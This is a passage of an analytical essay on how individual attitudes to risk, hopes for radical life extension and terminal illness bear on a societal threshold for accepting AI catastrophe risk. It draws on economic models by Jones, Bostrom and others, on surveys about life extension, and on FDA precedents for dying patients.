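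People also differ in γ and in wealth. Jones points out that poor people have more to gain from extra consumption and so would be more willing to gamble. With γ at 2, a year of life is worth 6 times annual consumption to an average American, but only 2.5 times their own annual consumption to someone who consumes half as much. At a yearly risk of 2%, the poorer person would want to use the AI and the average American would not, even though their utility functions are identical. A high r can therefore reflect poverty as well as tolerance for risk or an expectation of large benefits.

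Using a single γ for everyone hides these differences. Suppose half the population has a γ of 1.01 and half has a γ of 3. In the second model with 10% growth, the bold half would accept a risk of 35% and the cautious half 1.9%. Their average r is about 18%, but a single person with the average γ would accept only 4.9%. The three scales for combining people's r give thresholds between 3.6% and 22%. If a few people from the bold half decided for everyone using their own γ, they would accept a risk eighteen times as high as the cautious half would.

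### Models with separate parameters

Some theories of choice give attitude to risk its own parameter. In 1989 the economists Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin published a model with one parameter for how willing a person is to consume more in some years and less in others when she knows what is coming, and another for her attitude to risk. We first replace each possible future with a constant level of consumption she would find equally good, and then combine these levels using her attitude to risk.

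A stripped-down version shows how this applies to the AI decision. Let P be the constant level equivalent to the pause and S the one equivalent to success, with death at 0. If α (alpha) is her aversion to risk and lies below 1, then:

r = 1 − (P/S)^(1 − α)

Nora has S/P = 2 and α = 0, and Felix has S/P = 10 and α = 0.699. Both have an r of 50%, but Felix's would be only 19% if he expected as little from success as Nora does. A person with an α of 1 or more refuses any risk of death, so modelers need to take special care in how they treat death. The economists Juan Carlos Córdoba and Marla Ripoll have used preferences of this family to study the value of life.

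This approach lets us use choices without risk as evidence about S. We can ask how much a person would give up this year to have more in ten years, without asking her to risk her life. But her wish for steady consumption over time may be no better a measure of welfare than her choices between gambles. The approach also conflicts with Broome's hope that one scale will serve for both time and uncertainty.

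The philosopher Lara Buchak also separates risk attitude from size of benefit, by changing how probabilities enter the calculation. Expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the chance of getting it. In Buchak's theory, a person may weight an improvement by more or less than that chance. Suppose Felix's utility is his welfare, but he treats a 50% chance of an improvement as if it were 10%. Going ahead at a 50% risk is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 to him, the same as the pause.

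We could find out which theory describes him by offering a gamble that cannot kill him, such as a coin toss between ordinary life and success. If his utility is w^0.301, the toss has an expected utility of 1.5, so it is as good as 3.8 normal lives for sure. On Buchak's theory, it is worth 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9 normal lives. Buchak can work out both a person's utilities and the weights that person gives to probabilities from their choices alone, if the set of gambles is rich enough.

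Such a person, however, breaks the third condition behind von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because mixing each of two gambles with the same third gamble can change which of the two she prefers. Harsanyi's theorem then no longer applies to her. And even if we could perfectly separate Felix's hopes from his caution, that would describe only Felix, and we would still need a unit for comparing him with Nora.

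### Respecting, correcting or ignoring attitudes to risk

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 70%. Nora and Felix would both choose the pause. But going ahead gives them an expected total of 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 normal lives and the pause gives them 2, so a sum of expected welfare that leaves out their attitudes to risk favours going ahead. A society that followed this sum would make both of them gamble with their lives against their wishes.

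This is hard to defend if Felix has thought carefully about his choice. In *Welfare and autonomy under risk*, Cibinel (2024) argues that it is very hard to resist following a unanimous preference for one policy over another when the people who hold it are rational, know what is good for them and share the same evidence as the person deciding. Many answers to a survey about AI would not meet this standard. Someone may refuse a risk because she misunderstands small probabilities, or accept one because she has an unrealistic picture of success. It makes sense to correct such errors before adding up people's answers, but a considered dislike of gambling is not such an error.

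Respecting people's attitudes to risk also has a drawback, which Cibinel illustrates with two patients and two medicines. The first medicine will cure one patient completely, for a welfare of 10, and leave the other ill at 0, and each patient has an equal chance of being the one cured. The second will certainly bring both to a partial recovery, at 5. Both patients prefer the first medicine if they like risk and the second if they dislike it.

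The gamble always ends with one patient at 10 and the other at 0, and it should not matter which patient is which. So this unequal result must be better than 5 for each if the gamble is the better policy, and worse if partial recovery is. The ranking of the two results then depends on how the patients feel about risk, even though everybody's welfare is the same in both versions of the story. Anyone who believes that only welfare matters must reject this, and so must sometimes overrule a preference that everyone shares.

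Cibinel proves that anyone who gives up this belief must either fail to respect the value of welfare in at least one important sense or give some people's welfare priority because of those people's attitudes to risk, even when a decision involves no risk. The single dose of safe medicine shows how odd the second option can be. The utilities make Nora's claim equal to Felix's only because he is more cautious than she is, and caution seems irrelevant to who should get a dose that is certain to work.

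Fleurbaey and Zuber's normalization has the opposite effect. It assigns lower welfare to a population with more risk-averse people, so it treats risk aversion as a disadvantage.

Dietrich argues that Harsanyi tacitly assumed a society that is neutral towards risks to welfare, which overrules its members' attitudes, and proposes that society adopt their average attitude instead. In a simple version, we could average Nora's exponent of 1 and Felix's of 0.301, which gives 0.65, and apply the result to their total welfare. The threshold is then 1 − (2/12)^0.65, or 69%. This is more cautious than the 83% from adding up expected welfare, but at a risk of 60% society would still go ahead against the wishes of both.

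It seems best to let Nora and Felix's attitudes to risk set the threshold, but not to treat their utilities as evidence of who would gain more from success. They are the ones who would die, and they agree that 50% is the limit, so the threshold should be 50%. In a larger society, where people's limits differ, we can't separate the question of how much risk to accept from the question of who gains more, because the weight each person's r receives depends on how much we think she stands to gain or lose.

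People may also care about the risk of everyone dying together, which their own r leaves out. Jones notes that his model treats a 10% chance of human extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person has a 10% chance of dying either way. Many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and a society that agreed with them might accept less risk than any of its members would for themselves alone.

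## People who value radical life extension as utility monsters

Felix's caution hid how much he stood to gain from a success. Other people say openly that they want centuries of healthy life from it, which can make them utility monsters on some utility scales. In Robert Nozick's original example, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the monster gains far more from each sacrifice than other people lose by making it, so a utilitarian has to keep sacrificing them to the monster.

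Someone who values a very long life is a more believable utility monster than a creature that enjoys a loaf of bread more than a thousand hungry people would, because the gain can consist of ordinary years. A person who expects to live 1,400 years, and values the last of them as much as the first, need not feel anything more intensely than her neighbours do. Unlike the victims in Nozick's story, her neighbours don't have to give up resources to her, because anyone who survives can share the medicine that successful AI produces. But if society maximises total utility, the cautious among them may have to take part in a gamble that they would refuse.

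### Bostrom's go/no-go model

The figure of 1,400 years comes from Bostrom's simplest model, the go/no-go choice that gave a limit of about 97%. In rich countries, 0.05% to 0.08% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If medicine held everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07% for life, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or roughly 1,400. For life without the AI, Bostrom assumes a constant yearly risk of 1/40, or 2.5%, so people would live another 40 years on average.

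Call the yearly risk of death m₀ without the AI and m₁ after a success, and the quality of a year of life q₀ and q₁. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy if:

p < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

With equal quality, the result is again 97%. In an online reply to a critic, Bostrom wrote that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading, because the model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level. The paper also states that its analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy.

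The critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom lets p stand for the fraction of people who die. The same formula then favours a launch that would certainly kill 96 people in 100 and give the other four 1,400 years each, since the average rises from 40 years to 56. Here the survivors do resemble Nozick's monster. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing a random part of humanity may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the totals match. He also noted that some egalitarians object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance beforehand.

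### What discounting and waiting change

Bostrom's later models support more caution, mainly because they give less weight to distant years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a year of life that begins 24 years from now counts about half as much as this one, and even an endless life is worth 1/0.03, or 33, present years. Adding the annual risk of death to the discount rate makes ordinary life worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03) = 18.2 years and life after a success worth 1/(0.0007 + 0.03) = 32.6, so the go/no-go threshold falls from 97% to 44%. If life after a success is also twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

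Letting extra years lose value as life gets longer has a much smaller effect. Bostrom takes a typical curve from health economics, on which a life of w years is worth w^0.74. A person with this curve would accept at most a 40% risk of dying now to double her remaining years, so she would refuse a coin toss between the two, as Bostrom thinks nearly everyone would. But she would accept a 93% risk for 1,400 years. So a person can refuse the coin toss and still be close to a utility monster on the life-year scale.

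Society could also wait while safety research makes the AI less dangerous. Suppose p starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year. By Bostrom's formula, launching after about nine years, when the risk is 32%, maximizes life expectancy. One more year of research would then lower the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two thirds of them would otherwise have lived to benefit from a successful launch, so the gain and the loss roughly cancel.

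With a 3% discount rate, the best wait grows to about 15 years and the risk at launch falls to 23%. If life after a success is also twice as good, the best wait falls to about six years and the risk at launch rises to 37%. Bostrom's more detailed models assume that safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system. In these models, the best policy is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for a few months or years.

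The assumption of a constant death rate makes short pauses look more harmful than they are. By Bostrom's own count of deaths, about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, about a third of the 2.5% in his formula. The error is large for a pause of a few years but shrinks over longer delays, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

### An enthusiast and a moderate

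Suppose Ines expects 40 more years under a pause and 1,400 after a success, and values every year equally. Otto also expects 40 years under a pause, but only 60 after a success. If both are risk-neutral, the highest risk of catastrophe (r) that Ines would accept is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%, and the highest Otto would accept is 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

On the life-year scale, the pause is worth 80 years to the pair and success is worth 1,460. Their joint threshold is 1 − 80/1,460 = 94.5%, close to Ines's own 97.1%. Range normalization gives the two people equal weight, so their joint threshold is the mean of their individual thresholds, 97.1% and 33.3%, which is 65.2%.

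At a 90% risk, going ahead leaves Ines with 140 expected years, a gain of 100, and Otto with 6, a loss of 34. Going ahead therefore gives the higher total of expected life-years. Range normalization divides her numbers by 1,400 and his by 60, so her gain becomes 0.07 and his loss becomes 0.57, and the pause then has the higher total.

The difference is larger when enthusiasts are rare. At a 50% risk, Ines gains 660 years and Otto loses 10, so one person like her outweighs 65 people like him on the life-year scale, but only two under range normalization. The table shows the thresholds for a society made up only of people like Ines and Otto.

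| Share of people like Ines | Life-year scale | Range normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 45.5% | 34.0% |
| 10% | 79.4% | 39.7% |
| 40% | 93.3% | 58.9% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 65.2% |

Range normalization limits Ines's influence because success is worth 1 to her however long it lasts. If she came to expect 14,000 years instead of 1,400, the only change on her scale would be that ordinary life falls from 0.029 to 0.003. The pair's range-normalized threshold would rise only from 65.2% to 66.5%, and no length of life could push it past 66.7%. Their life-year threshold would rise to 99.4%.

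This scaling causes a problem in other decisions. Suppose society cancels the project, and a doctor can save only Ines or Otto, either of whom would then live the usual 40 years. On the same scales, those years count for 0.667 for Otto and 0.029 for Ines, which makes his claim 23 times as strong. Ines would lose out in an ordinary rescue because she would have enjoyed a very long life that nobody can now give her.

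If Otto expects so little only because he doubts that AI can slow ageing, he and Ines disagree about facts, and they might settle on even odds that success brings 1,400 years or 60. Each would then expect 730 years and accept a risk of up to 1 − 40/730, or 94.5%, whichever scale was used. Range normalization therefore protects Otto only as long as the two keep their separate beliefs. Their conflict would survive agreement on the facts only if Otto believed the medicine could work and still saw nothing to gain from living beyond those 60 years.

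### When there is no best outcome

Ines's scale has a top only because we treated success as a single outcome worth 1,400 years. In Bostrom's model, 1,400 years is an average, and individual lives have no maximum length. About one person in 22,000 would live for more than 14,000 years. If Ines values every year equally, her utility is unbounded: for any life she could have, some longer life would be better by any amount we choose.

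To normalize Ines's utility over whole lives, we have to choose a longest life and set its utility at 1. If we choose 14,000 years, an average success is worth only 0.1 to her. She then has a tenth of Otto's weight, and the pair's threshold drops from 65.2% to 39.1%. If we choose 140,000 years, it drops to 34.0%, almost exactly what Otto wants. Because her utility is unbounded, increasing the possible length of life makes her dominate the life-year sum but reduces her weight in the range-normalized sum toward zero.

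If success gave Ines an infinite expected lifespan, even a one-in-a-trillion chance of success would be better for her than the pause. She would then have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to normalize, like someone who refuses even the smallest risk of extinction. On the life-year scale, her infinite gain would outweigh the finite losses of any number of other people.

### Longer lives in Jones's model

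Ordinary risk aversion may not rule out such extreme results. In Jones's economic model, a γ of 2 or 3 kept the acceptable risk of extinction in the low single digits because extra wealth quickly loses its value, but this holds only if the AI makes people richer without helping them live longer. Jones also considers a case in which successful AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

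| γ | 10% yearly growth | 10% yearly growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Jones explains that longer lives and extinction risk are "in the same units". We can isolate the effect of the extra years by assuming that success leaves people no richer. With Jones's discount rate of 1%, a life with a 1% yearly risk of death is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years, and one with half that risk is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 66.7. The acceptable risk is then 1 − 50/66.7, or 25%, nearly all of the 26.5% in the bottom row.

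Every extra year of life adds the same utility before discounting, however high γ is. A person can therefore be very careful with her savings and still be like Ines. With a γ of 2, adding infinite wealth to the lower death rate would raise the threshold only from 29.0% to 30.4%.

Jones then lowers the discount rate until the future counts almost fully. If success brings infinite wealth and halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to about 91%, even with a γ of 3. If success brings only the wealth, the acceptable risk falls to 0.9%, since society would be risking a long future for a limited gain. Part of the 91% comes from counting people not yet born, because Jones holds the birth rate constant and fewer deaths make the population grow. But he shows that even with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50% risk to double everyone's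 lifespan.

### How many people want very long lives

Survey responses on life extension vary widely depending on what respondents are promised. In 2013, Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* asked Americans whether they would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let people live decades longer, to at least 120. Of those asked, 56% said no, although 68% thought most other people would say yes. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years (AP, 2013), about 11 years more than an American born at the time could expect.

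In a 2015 study by Donner and colleagues, 797 of 1,000 participants wanted to live to 120 or longer if guaranteed perfect physical and mental health, a condition the Pew question did not include. More than half of the 797, or about 40% of all participants, wanted an unlimited lifespan, according to *The American Public Increasingly Desires Life Extension*. This article appeared on a site that campaigns for longevity research, and promising perfect health is the most favourable way to ask the question. When two researchers in Texas asked about 900 adults whether they would take a pill to live forever at their current age, more said no than yes.

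*Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life* (McKeever, 2026) reports a newer survey of 1,000 American adults, in which 61% would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could. But 64% would choose a shorter life guaranteed free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with the frailty of old age. Only 9% saw ageing as a medical condition that science should actively try to treat.

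People are also divided on whether life extension would be good for society. In a 2013 Pew Research Center survey, 51% of Americans thought that treatments allowing the average person to live to 120 would be bad for society, and 41% thought they would be good. Those who had heard at least a little about the idea were almost evenly split. In McKeever's survey, 41% expected society to benefit if people could live beyond 150, and a quarter disagreed.

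None of these surveys included a question about what risk of death people would accept in return, so none measured r. Someone could want to live forever and still refuse any serious risk to get there. Asked about smaller sacrifices for ten more healthy years, a third of McKeever's respondents said they would give up alcohol, 15% their favourite food, and nearly a fifth nothing at all. After hearing that longevity treatments might cause cancer, 48% wanted clinical trials to proceed only with extreme caution, while 13% wanted them to proceed rapidly.

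The share of people like Ines is therefore probably well below the 40% who would like an unlimited lifespan in perfect health. But on the life-year scale, even a 1% share would raise the threshold by 12 percentage points.

### Whether speed is in the interest of people alive today

The case for faster AI might not depend on giving enthusiasts special weight if faster AI is better for most people now living. Barnett (2026) argues that it is in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*. He says that society cannot predict effects over billions of years and should focus on the people it can help now. He also argues that if AI systems killed everyone, they would probably carry on a civilization of their own, so the loss would be eight billion lives and not the whole future of intelligent life.

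On this view, whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how much risk each year of it removes. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability of extinction by ten percentage points. He would reject a ten-year delay that lowered it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in the meantime. At the current death rate, the number of deaths would be closer to 620 million, but that is still about 8% of the world's population, compared with an expected 1% saved from extinction.

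If every death counts the same, a year of delay has to remove about 0.8 percentage points of risk to be worthwhile. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would require a reduction of only about 0.1 points in existential risk, a broader category than extinction, so he would be roughly indifferent to Barnett's ten-year delay. He would go as low as 0.002 points if the only harm from waiting were the deaths of people now alive, with no added exposure to dangers such as nuclear war. He suspects that most people are nearer to 0.1 than to 1, since they care more about their children and the survival of humanity than about defeating ageing. Others in the same online discussion estimated that most people's threshold is anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

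These differences matter less if delay is very effective. Greenblatt thinks a well-timed slowdown of about five years could halve the risk. If the risk fell from 20% to 10%, each year of delay would remove two percentage points, which is enough to justify the delay even if every death counts the same. If the risk were 2% and took ten years to halve, each year would remove 0.1 percentage points, which is not enough if every death counts the same.

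Barnett believes that the risk is very low and that waiting would barely reduce it. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed the problems that came up. One reader objected that society finds it harder to adapt this way when a technology changes very quickly. The comparison also works poorly for a catastrophe that kills everyone, since nobody would be left to fix the problem.

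Counting deaths also implicitly favors the enthusiast's view, because it treats an 85-year-old who dies during a delay as losing as much as a ten-year-old who dies in a catastrophe. That is reasonable if success would have given both of them another 1,400 years. If people mostly want to reach 90 in good health, the child loses far more, and the loss from a year of delay is much less than 0.8 points.

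In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom's models leave out most of what people care about. They consider only the well-being of people now alive, while Häggström also cares about future generations. He doubts that an average person would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. He also thinks that nobody should build superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

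Häggström's guess about the average person is plausible but untested. If he is right, the 97% figure reflects what would maximize years of life, not what people want. A society that acted on it by summing life-years would then override the wishes of almost everybody, with only a few people like Ines in favour.

### Accepting the result, capping the gain or doubting the wish

A utilitarian could accept that Ines has more at stake. If there were only one safe dose of the AI's medicine, it would seem reasonable to give it to her, since she would gain 1,360 years and Otto only 20. But Otto would lose nothing by this, whereas the AI decision puts his life at risk. At a 94% risk of catastrophe, going ahead raises Ines's expected remaining life from 40 years to 84 and cuts Otto's from 40 to 3.6, so the total of expected life-years still rises. A utilitarian who accepts this must believe that a large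 enough gain for one person justifies almost certain death for another who gets hardly anything in return, which Nozick expected people to find unacceptable.

Another response is to stop counting years beyond some limit. If we count at most 80 future years for anyone, the pair's threshold on the life-year scale falls from 94.5% to 42.9%. With a limit of 200 years, it falls to 69.2%. The threshold depends largely on the limit, so the choice of limit needs a justification.

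One possible reason for a limit is what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, on which a person who has lived for about seventy years has had a full life and gains little from living longer. Bostrom thinks this view seems attractive mainly because old age now brings illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which a successful AI might remove. A limit also means that, in the sum, Ines gets the same utility from a success that just reaches it as from one that lasts ten times as long.

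Discounting is a gentler way to cap the gain. If we apply a rate of 3% a year to both people, the threshold is 32.6% on the life-year scale and 29.7% under range normalization, so the two scales give similar results. But Ines does not discount her own future, so applying the rate to her replaces her preferences with someone else's, as a fixed limit does.

It may be better to ask whether Ines's stated wish measures her welfare at all. Nobody has lived for even 150 years, and she may have little idea of what her nine-hundredth year would be like or how much she would have in common with the person living it. People's answers in the surveys also change easily with the wording. But people can undervalue later years too. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The people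 who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to go on living.

Doubts about stated preferences apply to cautious people too. Häggström imagines a defender of Bostrom's calculation who says that ordinary people are confused and would want the long life, a reply Häggström calls paternalism. Someone who overrules Ines because she cannot know what 1,400 years would be like needs to explain why Otto, who does not want them, is any better informed.

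We can test Ines's claim without deciding what is good for her. If she values every year equally and is neutral towards risk, she should accept almost a 50% risk of dying today to double her remaining 40 years. If she would accept at most 20%, her answer fits a curve where a life of w years is worth w^0.32. Living 1,400 years is then only about three times as good for her as living her remaining 40, so it counts as 126 years instead of 1,400, and the pair's threshold falls from 94.5% to 57%. If she would accept at most 10%, the threshold falls to 38%.

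This test assumes that the same utility curve holds from 80 years to 1,400, and it doesn't show whether she dislikes gambling or cares less about later years. But it relies on her own choices about a risk she can picture. If someone's choices don't bear out their enthusiasm for a longer life, the case for letting their utility dominate the sum is much weaker.

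## The terminally ill and the precedent of drug regulation

Ines accepts a high risk because she hopes for a very long life. A dying person can accept the same risk while hoping for much less, because the pause is nearly as bad for her as catastrophe.

Doctors and drug regulators have dealt with dying patients for decades, and they often let them take risks that they would not allow healthy people. This looks like a precedent for AI. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient who has only several months to live without an operation, and he considers this a better analogy for building superintelligence than Russian roulette.

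### The dead-anyway effect

Russian roulette illustrates how a high risk of death changes what people will give up to reduce it. Suppose someone forces a woman to play with a six-chamber revolver, but lets her pay to remove one bullet. Her chance of survival improves by one in six whether the gun holds one bullet or four. In *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) argue that a rational person should pay more when there are four, though people tend to feel that removing the only bullet is worth more. After removing one of four bullets, she still has a one in two chance of dying, and money is usually worth less to people if they die. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the dead-anyway effect.

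In their numerical example, a person with wealth w has a utility of ln w if she dies and 10 + 5 ln w if she lives, so an extra dollar is worth five times as much to her alive as dead. With a wealth of 50, she would give up 57% of it to remove the only bullet and 76% to remove one of four. For the same reason, a patient with a fatal disease may rationally spend almost everything she has on a small chance of a cure.

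Such spending is also limited because each dollar a person pays leaves her poorer and makes the next dollar harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but that one person facing the whole one-in-ten risk would be unlikely to pay that much. This limit disappears when society pays, so Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that society should not spend its money as freely as a dying patient would spend her own.

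Instead, they ask what people would agree to before they knew who would be at high risk. People would agree to multiply each person's willingness to pay by the value of an extra dollar to that person. In their example, someone almost certain to die would pay five times as much for a tiny improvement in her chances as someone almost certain to live. But an extra dollar is worth only a fifth as much to her, so the two improvements count equally after the correction. If everyone is equally wealthy and all the lives at stake are equally long and good, society should reduce risk wherever a dollar saves the most lives.

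The effect also depends on whether people can buy annuities and life insurance. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that the usual explanation assumes they can't. Pratt and Zeckhauser themselves prove that if people could insure against every outcome at fair prices, their total willingness to pay would not depend on how risk was spread among them.

A dying person cannot buy insurance against being left behind by a pause. The catastrophe–pause scale counts the rest of a person's ordinary life as 1, however short it is, so it reproduces the dead-anyway effect with time in place of money.

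### A patient with half a year left

Vera is terminally ill and has half a year left under a pause, but a successful AI would cure her and give her 20 years. Otto, the moderate from the earlier comparison with Ines, expects 40 years under a pause and 60 after a success. If both want to maximize their expected years of life, Vera's r is 1 − 0.5/20, or 97.5%, and Otto's is still 33.3%.

On the life-year scale, the pause is worth 0.5 + 40 = 40.5 years to the pair and success is worth 20 + 60 = 80, so their joint threshold is 1 − 40.5/80 = 49.4%. Range normalization gives the mean of their individual thresholds, 65.4%. If the pause is instead set to 1 for each of them, success is worth 40 to Vera and 1.5 to Otto, and the joint threshold is 1 − 2/41.5 = 95.2%.

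| Scale | Vera's share of the weight | Threshold for the pair | Threshold for one Vera and 99 Ottos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 25% | 49.4% | 33.5% |
| Range normalization | 50% | 65.4% | 34.0% |
| Pause at 1 | 96% | 95.2% | 46.9% |

The life-year scale removes most of Vera's dominance and stops her influence from growing as her death approaches. If she had a week left instead of half a year, the threshold with the pause at 1 would rise to 99.8%, but the life-year threshold would rise only to 50%.

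Ines could dominate the life-year scale because she has hundreds of years to gain. Vera's r is almost the same, but she cannot dominate the scale because she would gain only 19.5 years, slightly less than Otto's 20. She has less weight than Otto because she has only half a year to lose and he has 40. Someone who gives priority to the worse off could still object that she needs her 20 years more than he does, and Bostrom finds that such a priority favours launching earlier.

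Pratt and Zeckhauser's approach gives this scale some support. A person who had an equal chance of being Vera or Otto, and wanted as many expected years as possible, would expect 20.25 years under a pause and 40 after a success. She would therefore accept a risk of up to 1 − 20.25/40, which is again 49.4%. If she had only a 1% chance of being Vera, she would accept up to 33.5%. But someone who cared about more than the number of years, or who disliked gambling, would choose differently.

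The result also depends on how much Vera would gain from success. If it restored her to full health and gave her 60 years, as it gives Otto, her weight on the life-year scale would equal his, and the pair's threshold would rise to 66%. The AI might also succeed but produce her cure too late. If the chance of a cure in time were 10%, success would be worth 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 2.45 years to her, and her r would fall to 80%. If the chance were 1%, her r would be 28%, lower than Otto's. A dying person therefore has a very high r only if she expects the benefits to arrive quickly.

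### How American drug law treats dying patients

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Since 1938 the law has required proof that a drug is safe, and since 1962 it has also required proof that the drug works. Companies usually test a new drug in three phases. The first mainly tests safety in 20 to 80 people, the second includes up to several hundred patients, and the third includes several hundred to several thousand. A patient like Vera may die long before the last phase ends.

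In 1987, the FDA set up a formal system, now known as expanded access, for giving patients drugs that were still in trials. A year later, it adopted special rules for life-threatening and severely debilitating illnesses, reasoning that patients and doctors generally accept greater risks when an illness is this serious. The rules allowed approval after the second phase of trials if the evidence was strong enough. In 1992 it added accelerated approval, which lets it approve a drug for a serious illness based on an early sign, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company then has to confirm the benefit in further trials, or the FDA can withdraw the drug.

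These rules make concessions to people with little to lose, but they don't leave the decision entirely to the patient. The US government told the Supreme Court in 2007 that expanded access requires a serious or immediately life-threatening condition, no comparable alternative, and a possible benefit that justifies the risk. Supplying the drug must also not interfere with the trials that could lead to its approval. *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (Clement, Bucholtz and colleagues, 2007) explains that if patients could get any experimental drug outside a trial, companies might struggle to recruit enough people to find out whether it works. So even in medicine, one dying patient's choice can harm other patients, and the FDA takes this into account.

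In 2003 the Abigail Alliance, a group that campaigns for access to experimental drugs, sued for the right of terminally ill patients with no other options to buy drugs that had passed the first phase of testing. A panel of appeals court judges agreed with the group in 2006. The full court reversed that decision by eight votes to two on 7 August 2007, holding that the country's history and traditions did not support such a fundamental right, as FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007) reports. According to SCOTUSblog, the majority saw the patients' claim as a narrow one to drugs that nobody had yet found to be safe, while the dissenters saw it as "a right to save one's life". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

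The campaigners had more success in Congress, which passed the Right to Try Act in 2018. The Act lets patients with a life-threatening disease take an experimental drug without the FDA's permission if they have exhausted the approved treatments, cannot join a trial, and the drug's manufacturer agrees to supply it. The drug must have completed a phase 1 trial and still be in active development, and the FDA must not have put it on hold, as the Congressional Research Service's *Expanded Access and Right to Try* explains.

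Few people seem to have used the Act. The FDA's *Right to Try Annual Reporting Summary* lists 12 drugs for 2018 to 2022, four for 2023 and five for 2024. The agency does not publish the number of patients. *No Evidence for Trump’s Right to Try Claim* (2026), a FactCheck.org article, found nothing to support President Trump's repeated claim that the Act saved thousands of lives. By contrast, the FDA received 17,964 single-patient requests under expanded access in the fiscal years 2019 to 2023 and approved 17,806 (99%) of them. In a survey of 238 cancer doctors, 46% had tried to use expanded access and 14% Right to Try.

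The FDA therefore rarely kept an individual patient from an experimental drug. Under both systems, companies can refuse to supply one, and a former FDA official told FactCheck.org that companies turn down requests far more often than the agency does. A company seeking FDA approval also has little reason to bypass the agency. Supporters of the Act reply that it raised awareness of expanded access and pushed the FDA to simplify the application, which now takes about 45 minutes.

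Patients can still be frustrated when they want approval for a whole group rather than an exception for one person, as a recent dispute shows. In September 2025, the company uniQure reported that its gene therapy AMT-130 had slowed Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, by about 75% over three years. Surgeons inject the therapy deep into the brain through holes in the skull. The trial compared treated patients with similar untreated patients from a database. The FDA had agreed to accept this comparison as the main evidence, but in November 2025 it told the company that it no longer would. In Reason's *Huntington's patients shouldn't need the FDA's permission to take risks* (2026), the physician Jeffrey Singer grants that scientific doubts about the therapy are legitimate, but argues that informed patients and their doctors should decide whether it is worth the risk.

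Other changes in 2025 and 2026 have mostly aimed to speed up access. In February 2026, the FDA published draft guidance for gene and RNA therapies designed for patients with diseases too rare for a randomized trial. Companies could instead show that a therapy targets the specific biological cause of the disease, according to AABB's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Establishing Framework for Individualized Gene Therapies* (2026). They would still have to meet the legal standards for approval, according to McDermott's *FDA proposes new evidence playbook for individualized therapies*. An executive order in April directed federal agencies to make it easier to use Right to Try for psychedelic drugs, as the legal blog Notice & Comment reports. In June, members of Congress introduced a bill to extend Right to Try to individualized treatments, according to Rossmann (2026), in *Biggs Introduces Right to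 Try Bill*.

In 2025 the FDA began awarding vouchers that promised much faster decisions on drugs it considered national priorities. It is now phasing out the programme after months of inactivity, according to The Cancer Letter's *FDA shelves Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher program* (2026). In October 2026 the FDA started a broader effort to redesign how companies develop drugs for rare diseases (FDA, 2026).

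### Approval standards that depend on the disease

A regulator can mistakenly approve a drug that does not work or reject one that does. The usual standard limits the chance of the first mistake to 2.5%, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) instead look for the limit that would cause patients the least expected harm.

Their method starts with the probability that a new drug works. If it does not work, patients suffer side effects during the trial, and many more suffer them if the FDA approves it. If it does work, patients go without it during the trial, and for much longer if the FDA rejects it. The researchers estimate these harms from data on how much death and disability each disease causes in the United States. They then choose the number of participants and the strictness of the test that minimize the total expected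 harm.

For pancreatic cancer, the best limit on wrong approvals is between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the usual standard. For prostate cancer, it is between 1.2% and 1.5%, stricter than the usual standard. An earlier version of the paper, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), also gives 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA mentions no such change in the statistical standard in its published descriptions of its faster programmes, including accelerated approval.

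These figures depend on estimates of how harmful an ineffective drug would be and how likely a new drug is to work, so regulators could reasonably choose somewhat different limits. But the gap between the diseases is large because a person with pancreatic cancer loses little from a useless drug and a great deal if the regulator rejects one that works. Vera is in a similar position, since she loses little from catastrophe and a great deal from a pause.

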